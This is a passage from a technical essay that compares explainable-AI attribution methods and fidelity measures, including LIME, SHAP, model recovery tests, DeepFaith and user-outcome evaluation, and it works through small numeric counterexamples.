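Mattioli and colleagues put plain gradients, LIME and Integrated Gradients in three different groups. Han and colleagues raise a serious objection to this grouping, because their framework treats all three as one formula with different settings. Mattioli and colleagues could answer that a small technical change can reflect a deep change in assumptions, which is one of their main claims. But they classify a method largely by how its original paper justified it, and that need not affect what its scores mean. For example, they class LRP as interpretive partly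 because its inventors defined an explanation as terms that add up to the output, yet they class SHAP, which imposes the same kind of sum, as realist.

Mattioli and colleagues also weaken their own thesis. They accept that the boundaries between groups are not always clear and that later work can justify a method in another group's terms. They suggest that user studies could evaluate methods from every group, which would provide a common standard. They also cite Mittelstadt and colleagues' rival view that most of these methods produce simplified approximations, much like scientific models.

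The thesis is most convincing where the methods have different goals. HINT aims to agree with people and LIME aims to agree with the model, and changing the neighbourhood or loss weight doesn't turn one goal into the other. Among methods that all aim to match the model, a different set of removals can produce the reversals above even when their philosophies don't conflict.

### Models with known answers

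Comparison would be easier if researchers knew the correct explanation. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used a transparent model, for which the correct explanation is known, to test four fidelity measures, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation. They concluded that the measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

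Methods and measures can be compared directly on a transparent model when the correct answer is uncontroversial, such as which features the model uses at all. But seeing how a model works doesn't determine how much credit each feature deserves. For the formula x₁ × x₂, (1, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) are correct answers to different questions. A measure that works on a simple model may still fail on a large network.

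Han and colleagues propose a related test, called model recovery. If the model is linear, its linear surrogate should be identical to it. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10), plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the coefficients (3, 1) and pass. The other five methods return each coefficient times the feature's value, (3, 10), and fail. The same methods passed and failed in experiments on linear models of life expectancy. Han and colleagues therefore recommend methods that add noise when features are continuous, and methods that switch features off when features are yes/no. None of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values.

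Failing this test is not always a fault, because (3, 10) is correct for a baseline of zero. Here the scores can be converted between methods by dividing each attribution by the feature's value, which turns (3, 10) into (3, 1). This conversion fails for other functions, such as sin(πx) at x = 1. The output is 0 whether the feature is on or off, so a method that only switches it on and off gives it an attribution of 0. The slope at that point is −π, which cannot be obtained by dividing 0 by the feature's value.

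### One measure for every method

Researchers can also make scores comparable by applying the same measures to every method on the same task. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark that does this for attributions of image and text models. If the settings stay fixed, the scores differ only because the explanations do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found little consistency in how papers calculated such measures, and showed that the inconsistencies could significantly affect the results.

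Even when explanation methods are scored with the same measure, that measure may be unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology, where researchers also lack correct answers to check against. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) describes one test that treats each image as a judge ranking the explanation methods, then checks whether the judges agree. If method A scores higher on half the images and method B on the rest, A may have the better average, but that average is a poor guide to which method will score higher on the next image. Tomsett and colleagues found that the measures could be statistically unreliable, which makes rankings based on them untrustworthy.

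Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, instead compared measures by how often they rated a faithful explanation above a random one. This test can expose a useless measure, but it is easy to pass. In the product example, (1, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) both score higher than a poor attribution such as (−1, −1) under either kind of removal, but which of them scores best still depends on the kind of removal used.

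*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. Adding the scores together hides the disagreement and can also hide mistakes. For example, in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) average stability and fidelity into a "Trust Score", which they tested on malnutrition data from Madagascar. They treat a fidelity near 1 as a sign that the top features matter, but their formula gives a value near 1 when masking those features changes almost nothing.

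The direction of the fidelity term can change which method scores higher. In a neural network, masking LIME's top three features changed the output by about 2%, and masking SHAP's changed it by about 16%, yet LIME got the higher Trust Score, 0.812 against 0.729. Reversing the fidelity term puts SHAP ahead, at about 0.47 against 0.43. For another model, fidelity was about 0.62 for both explainers regardless of how many features the researchers masked, so nearly all of the difference in Trust Score came from stability.

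### Training on ten measures at once

*DeepFaith* tries to end the conflict by finding explanations that do well on every measure. Guo and colleagues write ten fidelity measures in one notation. Four correlate sums of attributions with changes in output, and six remove or restore features in order of importance. Guo and colleagues argue that an attribution with the highest possible correlation for every collection of removals is optimal on all ten.

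Their 2025 proposition assumes that such an attribution exists, but for the product function it doesn't. At (1, 1), removing nothing, x₁ and both inputs lowers the output by 0, 1 and 1 respectively, while an attribution (a, b) predicts drops of 0, a and a + b. The correlation is perfect only if b = 0 and a is positive. Removing x₂ instead of x₁ in this comparison changes the requirement to a = 0 and a positive b. No attribution meets both requirements. *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (2026), the conference presentation, nevertheless describes the existence of an attribution optimal on all ten measures as proved.

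The notation also changes one of the measures. Infidelity becomes a correlation, so it no longer distinguishes (1, 1) from (1/2, 1/2).

Even without a perfect attribution, a network might learn a good compromise. Guo and colleagues collect explanations from existing methods, discard near-duplicates and those that score poorly on any of the ten measures, and train an explainer on

α × (distance from the collected explanations) − (1 − α) × (correlation with changes in output).

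The weight α starts near 1 and falls towards 0, so the explainer imitates first and optimises the correlation later. For a vision transformer that classifies retinal scans, both parts improved the faithfulness estimate, which was 0.475 with the two combined, 0.231 with imitation alone and 0.104 with the correlation alone.

A method's average rank depends on which other methods are included in the comparison. The trained explainer had the best average rank on all 12 tasks, although it tied for first on two. The detailed results from 2025 are more mixed than the claim in *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* that it outperformed all earlier methods on all measures. On the retinal scans, the explainer's average rank was 3.4 and KernelSHAP's was 4.2, but KernelSHAP scored better on six of the ten measures. If we rank only these two methods, KernelSHAP comes out ahead, with an average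 rank of 1.4 to the explainer's 1.6.

The result also depends on which measures are counted separately. On the same task, the scores for region perturbation and deletion add up to almost exactly 1 for every method, and the IROF measure nearly repeats region perturbation. Three of the ten measures are therefore practically the same measurement, but they are counted three times. *DeepFaith* makes methods comparable on an agreed list of measures, but the choice of measures still has to be justified.

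### Comparing methods by what users achieve

These replies cover only attributions. The software library *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) scores attributions by insertion and deletion, but it scores concept-based explanations by reconstruction error, sparsity and stability. It also scores concepts for general usefulness.

Usefulness could serve as a common scale. An attribution, a short rule and a list of concepts have no shared loss, but researchers can give each to a different group of people and count the correct decisions each group makes. Researchers don't have to agree on units, baselines or the definition of an explanation to run this test. Plumb and colleagues ran a similar one for two models in their house-price study.

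However, the results apply only to the task. In the study by Nofshin and colleagues, faithful explanations clearly beat all the others on only one of four tasks. Performance also depends on how the explanation looks and what users already know, and it can even improve with an unfaithful explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out.

For the refused loan, researchers could give applicants different notices and count how many people with each notice find the mistake in their credit-use figure. This would compare the Shapley notice with any other kind on a measure that matters to applicants. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender's model used a protected trait would need a different test, and a different notice might do best on it.
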